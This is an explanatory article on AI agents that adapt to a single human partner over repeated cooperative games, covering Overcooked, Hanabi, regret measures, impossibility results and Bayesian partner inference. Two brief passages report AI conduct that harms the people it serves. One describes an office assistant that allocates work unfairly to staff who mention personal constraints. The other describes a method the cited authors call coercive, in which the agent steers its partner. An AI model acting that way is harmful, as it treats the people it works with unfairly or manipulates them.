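# How AI Agents Adapt to an Individual Human Partner in Repeated Cooperative Games

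## Repeated play with one partner: the games and the problem

In a cooperative game, all players receive the same score. Artificial intelligence researchers use such games to study how a computer player (the agent) can work with a person (the partner) it has never met. Most of this research looks at a first meeting. When the same two players play a series of episodes, each a complete play of the game, the agent can learn how this particular person plays and adjust, while the person learns about the agent and adjusts too. Work on such agents draws on reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error at earning a reward, and on older ideas from game theory about how people coordinate without talking.

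### Two cooks and two recipes

A very small game illustrates most of the difficulty. Two cooks, who can't talk to each other, must each start on soup or salad. The pair scores 1 point if both choose the same recipe and 0 otherwise. Neither recipe is better. This is one episode, and the same pair then plays again.

This recipe game is a smaller version of a puzzle that Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) pose in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Two strangers each pull one of ten identical levers and earn a point only if they pull the same one. They can only guess, so they score 0.1 points on average, compared with 0.5 for two strangers in the recipe game.

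A policy is a rule that gives a player's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation the player can face. Examples are "always soup", "flip a coin" and "cook whatever the other cook made last time". J(π, π′) is the average score that policies π and π′ earn together. A best response to π′ is any policy π that makes J(π, π′) as large as possible. The best response to "always soup" is "always soup", which earns 1. Against a coin-flipper, every policy is a best response because every policy earns 0.5.

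A convention is one of several workable ways to coordinate, and it succeeds only if both players follow it. The recipe game has two conventions. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) gives the example of driving on the right, which lets drivers avoid each other without knowing where the others are going. Conventions last because each player's policy is a best response to the other's. In the recipe game, a cook who switches to salad without their partner only loses points.

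### Overcooked and Hanabi

Most experiments use one of two larger games. One is the video game Overcooked, in the research version that Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks move around a small grid and can see all of it, including each other. At each timestep, a player steps in one of four directions, stays put, or interacts with the object in front, for example by picking up an onion or setting down a plate. The players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, then plate it and carry it to the serving counter, which earns both of them 20 points. An episode in their experiments lasts 400 timesteps. Of the five original kitchens, Cramped Room is so tight that the cooks bump into each other, while Forced Coordination separates them so that neither can finish a soup alone. *Unifying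 Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, by Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), counts more than 700 papers that use Overcooked to study play with unfamiliar partners. One variant, from *NestRL* by Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), is very close to the recipe game. The pair must settle on one of three salads, each needing an ingredient from each side of the kitchen, and plays five episodes in a row.

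*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed Hanabi, a card game for two to five players, as a test for AI. The deck holds 50 cards in five colours, ranked 1 to 5. Players see everyone's cards except their own. Together they try to build one stack per colour, from 1 to 5. On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in one teammate's hand. Each hint uses one of eight information tokens, and each discard restores one. If a player plays a card that is not the next one in its colour's stack, the team loses one of its three lives. The team scores a point for each card on the stacks, up to 25, or nothing if it loses all its lives.

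Hanabi hints are too scarce to describe every card, so players also infer meaning from which hint a teammate chooses. If a teammate points to a single red card, that card is probably playable, since there would be little reason to mention it otherwise. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) measures how far people go beyond the literal message. For every card played, it compares the actual outcome with the chance of failure given only the hints and the visible cards. In human pairs, plays failed about 26 percentage points less often than the literal information predicted. In simulated pairs of rule-based agents, the difference was −0.6 points, partly because those agents mostly played cards that were certain to succeed. The gap would probably be smaller for casual players than for the people in this study, who used an online platform whose community publishes its conventions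 and teaches them to newcomers (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026, *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*).

### Why self-play agents fail with people

Self-play trains an agent by having it play with copies of itself, which raises J(π, π). In the recipe game, a training run settles on soup or salad depending on chance events early on, and ends with a perfect score either way. Agents from two separate runs choose the same dish only half the time. Training doesn't reveal this problem because the agent never meets a cook who makes the other dish.

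Self-play had produced superhuman players of chess, Go and poker, but it failed in cooperative games. Carroll and colleagues explain this with two small game trees, which show that an agent can safely plan for a perfect opponent but not for a perfect teammate. In the competitive game, the agent expects 3 points and gets 7 if the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent aims for 8 points that depend on the human's best move, and a mistake leaves the pair with 1, the worst result on the tree.

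Sixty people played Overcooked with one of three agents. Two of the agents had trained only with other AI agents, one by self-play and one in a population. The third had trained with a simple model that imitated recorded human play, and it scored significantly higher overall. It was ahead in three of the five kitchens and about level with the better of the other agents in the remaining two. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top one and stood waiting for a soup there while the human filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, where the cooks circle a central counter, it kept going in one direction and colliding with people until they gave way.

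Clashing conventions cause only part of the loss in score with a new partner. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) showed in *OvercookedV2* that much of it occurs because a new partner brings about situations that the agent never saw in training. They compared agents' scores when paired with their own copies and with agents from separate training runs, then retrained the agents from a wider range of starting positions, still by self-play alone.

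| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: own copy / other runs | Wider starting positions: own copy / other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 / 257 | 259 / 255 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 200 / 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 184 / 140 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 269 / 198 |

In Forced Coordination the gap nearly vanishes. It shrinks by the smallest proportion in Coordination Ring, which fits the idea that moving clockwise and moving anticlockwise are competing conventions there. The result weakens the older evidence from Overcooked, because a low score with a stranger doesn't necessarily mean that the two players disagreed about anything.

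When a game does force a choice among conventions, agents trained together clearly struggle with new partners. In the three-salad kitchen, Biswas and colleagues found that such agents succeeded in every episode with their training partners but in only 18.75% of episodes with unseen ones. Even agents that had settled on the same salad often failed together, apparently because they had also developed private signals. Training in many different kitchens does not remove the problem. Zhang and colleagues used a game in which both players must walk to the same one of two goals, and their self-play agents coped with new goal positions but scored lower with new partners.

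Large language models have the same problem even without any self-play on the game. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested them on a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which. She can signal to him with a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that he sees the animal himself. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. In one episode, Gemini 3 Pro turned on the light to mean "cat", GPT-5.2 read it as "dog", and each model's written reasoning described its own code as the usual or natural one. Greater capability did not reliably help, as the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

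### A robust policy or an adaptive one

One of two broad answers is a robust policy, which does acceptably with many partners without working out which one it has. In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) train an agent against the least favourable mix of possible partners to raise its worst-case result. Removing the wall in the cat-and-dog game is also robust. It secures 5 points with any Bob who reports what he sees, while a pair with a shared code would earn 10.

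An adaptive policy changes its behaviour with what it has observed of this partner. The recipe game shows what that is worth. Suppose the partner always cooks soup or always cooks salad, and the agent does not know which. An agent that ignores the past chooses soup with some probability p. It earns p per episode with the soup cook and 1 − p with the salad cook. The two numbers always add up to 1, so no choice of p gives full score with both, and the best worst case is 0.5, from flipping a coin. An agent that flips a coin once and afterwards copies the partner's last recipe can miss only the first episode. Over a series of five, the expected scores are:

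| Agent's policy | With the soup cook | With the salad cook |
|---|---|---|
| Always soup | 5 | 0 |
| Flip a coin every time | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Flip a coin once, then copy the partner | 4.5 | 4.5 |

From the second episode on, the copying agent gets full score with either cook, and no robust policy can match that. It loses the missing half point in the first episode, while it finds out which cook it has. Sriraman and colleagues similarly note that a trained agent that adapts may score below a specialist built for a single partner, because it loses points while adapting. This loss grows with the number of conventions. With ten levers and only the score to go on, an agent that tries them one after another misses 4.5 times on average before it finds a stubborn partner's lever.

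Adapting to a partner helps only if different partners have different best responses. *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (2022) points out that partners can behave very differently and still share the same best response. Cramped Room seems to be close to that case, at least among trained agents, since agents from separate training runs score almost as well with each other as with their original partners. A person's preferences can make adaptation necessary even when a high score doesn't require it. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an Overcooked kitchen in which tomato soup takes more steps than onion soup. An agent trained there with a population of simulated onion cooks spoils the soup of a person who dislikes onions and fetches only tomatoes.

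Training an agent with many different partners is not enough to make it adapt to each one. Biswas and colleagues warn that the agent may simply learn behaviour that works tolerably with all of them, or may ignore its partner altogether.

### The hidden partner and three time scales

Both players in Overcooked see the whole kitchen, but the agent cannot see its partner's policy. The same kitchen can require different moves depending on who controls the other cook. Researchers call the problem partially observable because the partner's policy is in effect a hidden part of the game's state. In Hanabi, both the partner's policy and some of the cards are hidden.

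Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) write this down compactly in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*. Let z stand for the partner's style, s for the state of the kitchen, a for the agent's action and b for the partner's. A partner of style z takes action b with probability μ_z(b | s). The chance that the kitchen moves to state s′ is then

T_z(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b μ_z(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b),

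where T gives the ordinary rules of the game. The style z enters only through what the partner does, so the agent can learn about it only by watching, and it has to act while it is still unsure. In the recipe game one look settles the matter if the partner never varies. A person who usually makes soup and now and then makes salad leaves the agent with probabilities, which researchers call its belief.

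The hidden part can also change, and the timing matters. Within an episode, a player can react to what the other is doing. Carroll and colleagues saw people learn an agent's fixed delivery route during a game and step out of its way. Players can't react this way in the recipe game, because each cook makes only one choice.

Between the episodes of a series, the agent can use what it saw last time if it keeps its memory. The person may also have changed. Suppose both cooks copy each other's last recipe and happen to start on different ones. They will swap recipes forever and never score, though they would sometimes score if each chose at random. Experiments have covered this time scale only a little. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, tested their agents with 73 people, but in games of only 200 timesteps with each agent. Hayler and colleagues list adaptation to a partner across repeated episodes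 as a setting that the standard framework for first meetings leaves out.

The third kind of change is a switch to a new partner. What the agent learned about the previous partner may then mislead it. For example, an agent that has just played ten episodes with someone who makes soup has no reason to start on soup with a stranger. It has not yet seen the new partner do anything, so its first move depends entirely on what its designer assumed about the people it might meet.

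## Choosing what to assume about the partner

The designer must decide whether to assume that the partner will play the same way throughout the series, switch styles for reasons unrelated to the agent's play, or adapt to the agent.

In the recipe game, a wrong guess can cost the whole series. Suppose the two cooks start on different recipes and play five episodes. An agent that expects a fixed partner copies the partner's last recipe. An agent that expects the partner to adapt keeps making its own recipe and waits for the partner to come over. The scores are:

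| Agent's policy | Partner who never changes | Partner who copies the agent's last recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the partner's last recipe | 4 | 0 |
| Keep making its own recipe | 0 | 4 |

### The hidden-parameter Markov decision process

One formal framework can express all three assumptions. Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions, the chance of each next state and the rewards. *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013) extends this to families of similar tasks, such as swinging bats of different lengths, where the agent can't see the length but it affects how the bat moves. *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) treats another player's strategy as the hidden parameter.

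For a partner, the hidden-parameter Markov decision process (HiP-MDP) is a list of seven items, ⟨S, A, Z, T, R, H, P⟩:

- S is the set of states of the game.
- A is the set of actions open to the agent.
- Z is the set of hidden parameters, here the partner's possible styles z.
- T(s′ | s, a, z) is the chance of each next state, written T_z(s′ | s, a) earlier.
- R(s, z) is the reward in state s, which may also depend on the partner's style.
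- H is the number of timesteps in an episode.
- P gives the probability of each z before the agent has seen anything.

If the agent knew z, it would face an ordinary Markov decision process. It doesn't, so it starts with the belief P about z. The three assumptions differ only in how the partner's style in one episode, zⁱ, leads to the style in the next, zⁱ⁺¹. Below, τⁱ is the record of states, actions and rewards in episode i, and the rule f gives the probabilities of the next style.

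| Assumption | Next style | Example in the recipe game |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | zⁱ⁺¹ = zⁱ | Always makes soup |
| Switching | Drawn from f(zⁱ) | Changes recipe with probability 0.1 after each episode |
| Adapting | Drawn from f(zⁱ, τⁱ) | Makes whatever the agent made last time |

Doshi-Velez and Konidaris assumed that z is drawn once per task and stays fixed until the next task begins, and that the agent knows when that happens. This makes inference much easier because evidence from earlier in a task still applies later in it.

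If the partner can switch styles, an observation becomes less informative as it ages. Suppose the partner in the table made soup last time and the agent has seen nothing since. The chance of soup is 90% in the next episode, 82% in the one after that, and about 55% after ten episodes. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) lets the partner switch even in the middle of an Overcooked episode. Its agent scores each candidate style by how well it predicts the partner's next action, using a rule called fixed share that keeps some weight on every style in case the partner changes. Over T timesteps with N candidate styles and a partner who plays in m separate stretches, the rule's total loss exceeds that of the best sequence of styles by at most the order of √(T(m ln N + m ln(T/m))). The average excess per timestep therefore shrinks towards zero if switches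 are rare. This guarantee covers how well the agent predicts the partner's behaviour, but not whether the agent could have improved that behaviour by playing differently.

Experiments on switching usually swap one simulated partner for another. *CooT* (2025) did this in Coordination Ring with partners of opposite preferences, such as one rewarded for standing still and one penalized for it. The agent recovered quickly after a swap, taking 3.67 episodes on average, and never more than six, to reach the score it would have had without the swap. However, the experiment only tested changes that the agent's own behavior had not caused.

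The adapting assumption covers changes that the agent causes. In an example from Xie and colleagues, a driver slows down when the self-driving car ahead brakes. If the car braked for no apparent reason, the driver overtakes it the next time they meet. Because each action affects both the current score and the partner's later behaviour, the agent has to maximise its reward over the whole series of interactions.

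The assumption that the partner adapts covers the other two, because a fixed partner is a switching partner who never switches, and a switching partner is an adapting partner who ignores τ. However, *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) proves that this assumption cannot work if f is left completely open.

### Two kinds of regret

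Regret is the gap between what a player scored and what it could have scored. Let G(a, b) be the score when the agent plays a and the partner plays b, and let aᵢ and bᵢ be their actions in episode i. The usual measure, external regret, compares the agent with the best single action in hindsight:

external regret = max over a of Σᵢ G(a, bᵢ) − Σᵢ G(aᵢ, bᵢ).

Both sums contain the same bᵢ. The comparison assumes that the partner would have done exactly the same whatever the agent did, which is false for a partner who adapts. Adaptive regret lets the partner react:

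adaptive regret = max over π of (expected total score if the agent had followed π from the start) − (expected total score of the agent's actual policy),

where π ranges over fixed strategies and the partner responds to each one in their own way.

Loftin and Oliehoek use a small game to show how far the two can diverge. Both players receive the number in the cell.

| | Partner plays first | Partner plays second | Partner plays safety |
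|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays first | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent plays second | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The partner follows a "grim trigger" strategy. They begin with either their first or their second action and stick to it as long as the agent matches it. After a single mismatch, they play it safe forever.

Suppose the partner starts with their first action and the agent with its second. Over 100 episodes, the pair scores 0 in the first and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 99. Against the partner's recorded actions, always playing the agent's first action would have scored 101, so external regret is 2, and its average per episode approaches zero as play continues. But an agent that had played its first action from the start would never have set off the trigger and would have scored 200. Adaptive regret is therefore 101, or about 1 point per episode, and the total keeps growing as play continues.

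No agent can avoid this risk on its first move. If it starts with "first" with probability p, its expected long-run average is 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p against a partner who starts with "first", and 2 − p against one who starts with "second". The lower of these two averages is highest at p = 1/2, where both equal 3/2. The agent can't guarantee more than this, although with the right first move it could have averaged 2 with either partner.

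### Partners who forgive

Few people would punish a single mistake forever, so a natural remedy is to assume that the partner will eventually forgive. The two ways to do this differ in how long the partner may take.

With a flexible partner, an agent that commits to a fixed strategy will soon earn close to that strategy's long-run average reward, whatever has happened so far, and a single limit on the wait holds for every possible history. With an open-ended partner, some fixed strategy still leads to the best long-run average reward after any history, but the wait may depend on what came before.

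Fictitious play, one of the oldest models of learning in games, does not meet the flexibility requirement. In this model, a player counts how often the other has chosen each action and plays the best response to those frequencies. If the agent has made salad 100 times and wants to change to soup, a partner who uses fictitious play still expects salad, and will keep making it until the agent has made soup about 100 times too. After 1,000 salads, the wait is about 1,000 episodes. No single limit on the wait holds for every history, so the partner is not flexible, but they are open-ended, because they eventually switch to soup. A partner who remembers only the agent's last ten recipes and follows the majority would switch after six soups. Loftin and Oliehoek accept that a finite memory makes cooperation learnable, but consider the assumption too restrictive.

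Fictitious play is also an example of passive learning. A passive learner takes the other player's behaviour as given and responds to it. An active learner chooses some of its actions to influence what the other player will do later, for example by making soup ten times in a row to see whether the partner follows. Two passive learners can keep switching in response to each other, like the two copying cooks who swap recipes for ever. An active learner can end this cycle by repeating one action, but it has to decide how long to repeat it before concluding that the partner will not follow, and the impossibility theorem depends on that decision.

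### The impossibility theorem

In *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*, Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024) prove that no learning algorithm can reliably cooperate with every open-ended partner. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, for any algorithm, randomised or not, and any small ε, there is a repeated game and an open-ended partner that leave the algorithm with an average adaptive regret of at least 1/2 − ε per episode.

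The proof constructs a partner based on the agent's algorithm, as the three-column game illustrates. If a partner always plays the safety action, the agent may eventually settle on its first action, settle on its second, or keep switching forever. It can't settle on both, so for at least one of them the probability of settling is at most 1/2. The constructed partner waits for the agent to play that action, which we will call the awaited action.

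The partner plays the safe action until the agent has chosen the awaited action for many episodes in a row. The partner then plays the matching action, and the pair starts to score 2. If the agent breaks the run, the partner starts over and requires a longer one. In Loftin and Oliehoek's illustration, the partner predicts that the agent will play its first action for n more rounds and then switch, so it waits for n + 1. An agent that will ever switch will almost always do so before completing the required run.

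This partner is open-ended, because an agent that commits to the awaited action for good will always get them to cooperate eventually. But the agent cannot find out which action that is, since the partner plays safety in either case. An agent that keeps experimenting almost never passes the test, and one that settles picks the wrong action at least half the time. Its expected average is at most slightly above 3/2, the same as against a grim trigger, so forgiveness without a time limit gains the agent nothing. The size of the loss depends on the safety action. If that action's payoff were 0 instead of 1, the guarantee would be 1 out of a possible 2, which is the theorem's 1/2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

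### How far the result reaches

The theorem is a worst-case result that shows each algorithm fails with some partner, but not how common such partners are. To behave this way by accident, a person would have to be slightly more patient than the agent every time. The theorem rules out a guarantee that doesn't depend on the starting probabilities P in the HiP-MDP, but a designer who trusts P can still aim for a high average over likely partners and accept a loss with a rare one. For example, an agent that scores 2 with 99 partners and 1 with the hundredth averages 1.99.

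The theorem also concerns endless play, in which the partner can always demand a longer run. People play only five or ten episodes, but mistakes can be even harder to recover from in a short series. Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin (2025), in *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents*, point out that when the number of rounds is limited, even a forgiving partner can have the effect of a grim trigger. A partner who needs six episodes to regain trust never regains it in a five-episode series. The paper's example is an office assistant that hands out work unfairly to people who have mentioned personal constraints. The staff stop mentioning their constraints, the assistant doesn't know to ask, and the manager gives up on the assistant.

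Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, proved related limits for games with many states and a finite number of episodes. Their measure, policy regret, uses the same kind of comparison as adaptive regret. If the other player can remember everything, then for every learner there is an opponent that makes its regret grow in proportion to the number of episodes. The opponent in their proof relies on its memory of the first episode, much as a grim trigger does.

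In these larger games, assuming that the other player has a limited memory and a fixed rule of response is still not enough to make learning feasible. The learner may have to try a large share of its possible policies, because each could draw a completely different response. Even a game with two actions, five states and four timesteps has 2²⁰ deterministic policies, more than a million. Learning becomes feasible if the other player is also consistent, meaning that similar policies get similar responses. Regret then grows only with the square root of the number of episodes. Consistency seems fair to assume of most people, who are unlikely to change their whole approach because the agent set down one plate somewhere else. The model is also harsher than real play because the other player reacts to the learner's whole policy, while a person sees only its moves.

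### Assuming that the partner adapts sensibly

Loftin and Oliehoek propose limiting the reasons a partner might change its behavior by assuming that partners adapt rationally. The partner in the proof does not adapt rationally, because while the agent holds the wrong action, the partner could match it and score 2 but keeps playing the safe action and scores 1.

In *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems*, Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek (2023) turned this idea into two conditions. A partner is consistent (in a different sense from Nguyen-Tang and Arora's) if their average external regret is small against any player they might meet. Two partners are compatible if, when they play together, they do about as well as in some equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both of them. The authors doubt that people literally minimise external regret, so they also offer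 a weaker version of consistency that only requires a player to do about as well as fictitious play would have.

In a game with a shared and known score, the theorem no longer applies if we assume only that the partner is consistent, because this rules out the stubborn partner used in the proof. The agent picks one of the best conventions and never leaves it. If it makes soup every time, a partner who always made soup would score 1 per episode, so a consistent partner's average must also end up close to 1.

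Cooperation can fail again when the agent doesn't know what the partner wants, as with the person who dislikes onions. Loftin and colleagues' 2024 paper studies players with private preferences and shows that consistency and compatibility together do not ensure cooperation with a newcomer. Members of a group may begin with a secret handshake, a sequence of moves through which they learn each other's preferences. With two actions and a handshake of ten moves, an outsider who guesses has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting it right. If the handshake fails, the partner falls back on a selfish but consistent strategy and may never reveal their preferences.

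The authors' answer is to let the agent study recordings of members playing one another. It imitates a member for the first k episodes, long enough to reach a good joint pattern of play, and then commits to a strategy that leaves a consistent partner no better option than to continue the pattern or move to one they like more. The benefit is that the agent need not imitate anyone for the whole series. With A actions, Θ possible preferences and D recorded series, the error from imperfect imitation is at most

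A^(2(k+1)) · Θ · k² · log D / D.

The amount of data needed grows exponentially with k, but no longer with the full length of the series. The amounts are still far beyond any human study. For two actions, two possible preferences and k = 5, the formula requires about 36 million recorded series to bring the error below 0.1. Imitating all of a 20-episode series would require more than 10¹⁸ series. These are upper bounds, and real groups of people may be much easier to learn from. The method also relies on the agent steering its partner, and the authors describe the final stage as coercive.

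Loftin and Oliehoek also propose a cognitive hierarchy, which limits how deeply each player reasons about the other. A level-0 player doesn't model its partner, a level-1 player adapts to level-0 players, and a level-2 player adapts to level-1 players. The proof doesn't apply under this assumption because it requires a partner designed to outlast the specific agent it faces, whereas a level-1 partner adapts only to level-0 players. Biswas and colleagues have since trained agents using similar levels. Like any assumption about f, the hierarchy fails with people who change for other reasons, such as boredom or a wish to try something new.

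The strongest guarantees come from specifying how both sides learn. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives one learning rule to a person and another to an assistant. The person knows what they want in each round, the assistant sees only the person's action before choosing its own, and both receive the same reward. Under these rules, the person rarely changes plan and the assistant keeps up with the changes. Together they reach about 63% of the score of the best joint plan, minus a loss that shrinks slowly. The pair may need 10,000 times as many rounds to cut the average loss to a tenth. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share than 63% unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

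People will not follow the rule assigned to them, so the result describes what a well-matched pair could achieve more than what an agent can expect from a stranger. The result also requires that earlier play never affects what the person wants, though their wants may change from round to round. The paper proves that when earlier play does affect those wants, there are fundamental limits on how well any assistant can learn to help.

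## Inferring which kind of partner one has

A designer who can list the kinds of people an agent is likely to meet can leave it to the agent to work out from play which kind it has. The usual method applies Bayes' rule, a formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. It has five steps:

1. List the partner types. Each type z is one possible policy, μ_z.
2. Set the starting probabilities P, called the prior.
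3. When the partner acts, work out how likely each type was to do that. This number is the type's likelihood.
4. Multiply each type's probability by its likelihood, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
5. Choose an action using the new probabilities, and go back to step 3.

If p(z) is the current probability of type z and the partner takes action b in state s, step 4 is

p_new(z) = p(z) · μ_z(b | s) / Σ_z′ p(z′) · μ_z′(b | s).

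### Two types of cook

In the recipe game, let type A make soup with probability 0.8 and salad with probability 0.2, and let type B do the reverse. The agent has no reason to favour either type, so it initially gives each a probability of 0.5. If the partner makes soup, the probability that the partner is type A rises to (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

Longer runs are easier to follow as odds. Type A is four times as likely as type B to make soup, so each soup multiplies the odds for A by 4 and each salad divides them by 4. Starting from even odds, five soups in a row bring them to 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1. The agent should make soup whenever type A is more likely. Making soup scores 0.8 per episode on average if the partner is type A.

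The prior matters mostly at the start. An agent that began at 9 to 1 in favour of type B would switch to type A after two soups, because together they favour type A by 16 to 1. But two episodes are a large part of a five-episode series.

The same arithmetic makes the agent slow to notice a change in its partner. Suppose that after five soups the partner starts making only salad. Five salads bring the odds back to even, and the sixth makes type B more likely. After 20 soups, it would take 21 salads to make type B more likely. The delay grows with the length of the history, as it does with a partner who uses fictitious play.

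### Fixed share

Fixed share, the rule mentioned earlier for partners who switch styles, shortens this wait by returning a little probability to every type after each update. *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) traces it to work by Herbster and Warmuth on making predictions when the best source of advice changes over time. In the version that *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share* (2010) describes, the agent keeps a fraction 1 − α of each type's probability and redistributes the rest according to the prior:

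p_shared(z) = (1 − α) · p_new(z) + α · P(z).

With α = 0.1 and the same observations as before, type B becomes more probable than type A after two salads instead of six. The table gives the probability of type A just after each observation.

| The partner has made | Plain Bayes | Fixed share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 soups | 99.9% | 98% |
| 5 soups, then 1 salad | 99.6% | 78% |
| 5 soups, then 2 salads | 98% | 43% |
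| 5 soups, then 5 salads | 50% | 3% |
| 5 soups, then 6 salads | 20% | 2% |

Fixed share keeps the odds for type A below about 15 to 1 at the start of the next episode, no matter how many soups the partner makes, so two salads are then enough to reverse them.

The drawback is more false alarms with a steady partner. A true type A makes salad one time in five, so it has about a 27% chance of making salad twice in a row at some point in the next ten episodes. Whenever this happens, the agent wrongly concludes that its partner is type B. With plain Bayes, the chance of that mistake over the same ten episodes is about 1 in 6,000.

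The designer has to choose α, and *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) points out that the best results require guessing the right switching rate before seeing any data. Setting α = 0 gives plain Bayes, and α = 1 throws away everything the agent has learned. With two equally likely types, half of the redistributed probability goes back to the type it came from, so α = 0.1 amounts to assuming a 5% chance that the partner changes type after each episode.

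### Working out what a partner is doing

In the recipe game, the designer writes down how often each type makes soup. In an Overcooked kitchen, a partner takes dozens of small steps, too many for the designer to specify each one's likelihood by hand. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) calculate these likelihoods by inverse planning in *Too many cooks*. Their method, Bayesian Delegation, plans how a competent cook would carry out each sub-task, such as chopping a tomato, and checks how well the partner's moves fit each plan.

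A "type" here is an allocation of cooks to sub-tasks. With two cooks and two sub-tasks there are four allocations: two in which the cooks split the work, and two in which they both work on the same thing. The prior rules out sub-tasks that cannot start yet and favours those that the cooks can finish quickly. If the partner is working on sub-task k, the probability of a move b in state s is proportional to

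exp(β · Q_k(s, b)),

where Q_k(s, b) is the future reward the partner can expect on that sub-task after making the move. The number β expresses how competent the agent assumes its partner to be. At β = 0 every move is equally likely, so watching teaches the agent nothing. At a very high β, one clumsy step can rule out the sub-task that the partner is actually doing.

The agent updates its belief at every timestep and plans its next move as if the most likely allocation were certain. Wang and colleagues tested the agent in nine combinations of kitchen and recipe, where the cooks had up to 100 timesteps to finish a dish. They compared it with versions that lacked the informed prior or the updates, and with a greedy agent that ignores its partner and does whatever it can finish soonest. The table gives the average number of timesteps taken, so lower is better.

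| Agent | Prior favours quick sub-tasks | Updates its belief | With its own copy | With other kinds of agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | Yes | Yes | 35.3 | 48.3 |
| Uniform priors | No | Yes | 50.4 | 48.8 |
| Fixed beliefs | Yes | No | 37.6 | 50.0 |
| Greedy | – | – | 71.1 | 63.4 |

When the agents were identical, a sensible prior helped far more than updating did. They took 15 more timesteps without the prior, but only about 2 more without the updates. These figures are averages, and updating is essential in some cases. In one kitchen, a counter separated the cooks and they could assemble a salad in three different orders. Agents that never updated could agree on an order only by luck.

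Wang and colleagues had 45 people watch six scenes of two cooks at work and judge who was doing what, but had nobody play with the agents. The viewers' average judgments were closer to Bayesian Delegation's beliefs than to those of the four alternatives tested.

### Acting on what the agent has inferred

A correct belief about the partner does not help if the agent keeps following an old plan. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, study this problem in agents that use a large language model to choose their next skill, a multi-step job such as chopping or plating. Their BayesBeliefAgent keeps a belief about the partner's current skill. The prior is based on how often the partner seems to have used each skill so far, with 1 added to every count so that no skill starts at zero. The likelihood of each skill is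 the probability that the agent's own movement program would make the partner's observed moves while carrying out that skill.

The agent's belief about its partner's skill goes into the language model's prompt and can also trigger a change of plan. If the belief is stable and confident, and the partner does something unlikely under it, the agent drops its own current skill and has the language model choose again. The agent checks for unlikely moves before the Bayesian update, because the update may shift the belief to a new skill that makes the partner's move look normal.

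Goel and colleagues tested BayesBeliefAgent in three kitchens with 12 simulated partners that preferred different jobs. In the open kitchen, it identified the partner's skill correctly 79% of the time, compared with 78% for ProAgent, an earlier language-model agent. But even when ProAgent identified the skill correctly, it chose or continued an unsuitable skill 41% of the time, compared with 20% for BayesBeliefAgent.

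The alarm seems to contribute more than the prompt. With partners who preferred plating and washing in the open kitchen, the full agent's average reward was 1,533, compared with 1,405 with only the alarm, 1,190 with only the prompt and 1,080 with neither. An agent that replanned every ten timesteps did about as well as the full agent, at 1,490, but replanned 43 times per episode instead of twice. All these rewards varied a lot, with standard deviations of 400 or more for the four versions of the agent, so the halved rate of unsuitable choices is the better evidence.

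The method does not make up for a weak planner. In the ring-shaped kitchen, two agents trained by reinforcement learning scored higher than BayesBeliefAgent with every group of partners. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, none of the language-model agents had an average score above 45. The designers also wrote the list of skills by hand, and they have not yet tested the agent with people.

### Matching people to a library of policies

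In *Individualized Mutual Adaptation in Human-Agent Teams*, Li, Ni and colleagues tested their agent with people. The agent infers its human partner's playing style, which can last from game to game. They used Team Space Fortress, in which two players fly spaceships against a fortress. The bait draws the fortress's fire, which opens the fortress's shield, and the shooter then attacks through the gap. Each game lasts one minute, and the score is the number of times the team destroys the fortress.

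Li and colleagues built a library of 13 bait policies and 11 shooter policies, had every bait play with every shooter, and recorded the scores in a table. Before each new game, the agent finds the library policy that gives the highest average log probability to the person's recent moves, then plays as that policy's best partner in the table. This is equivalent to applying Bayes' rule with a uniform prior to only the recent moves and choosing the most likely type. Because the agent discards older moves, it can follow a change in the person's style, but its inference does not become more certain as evidence accumulates.

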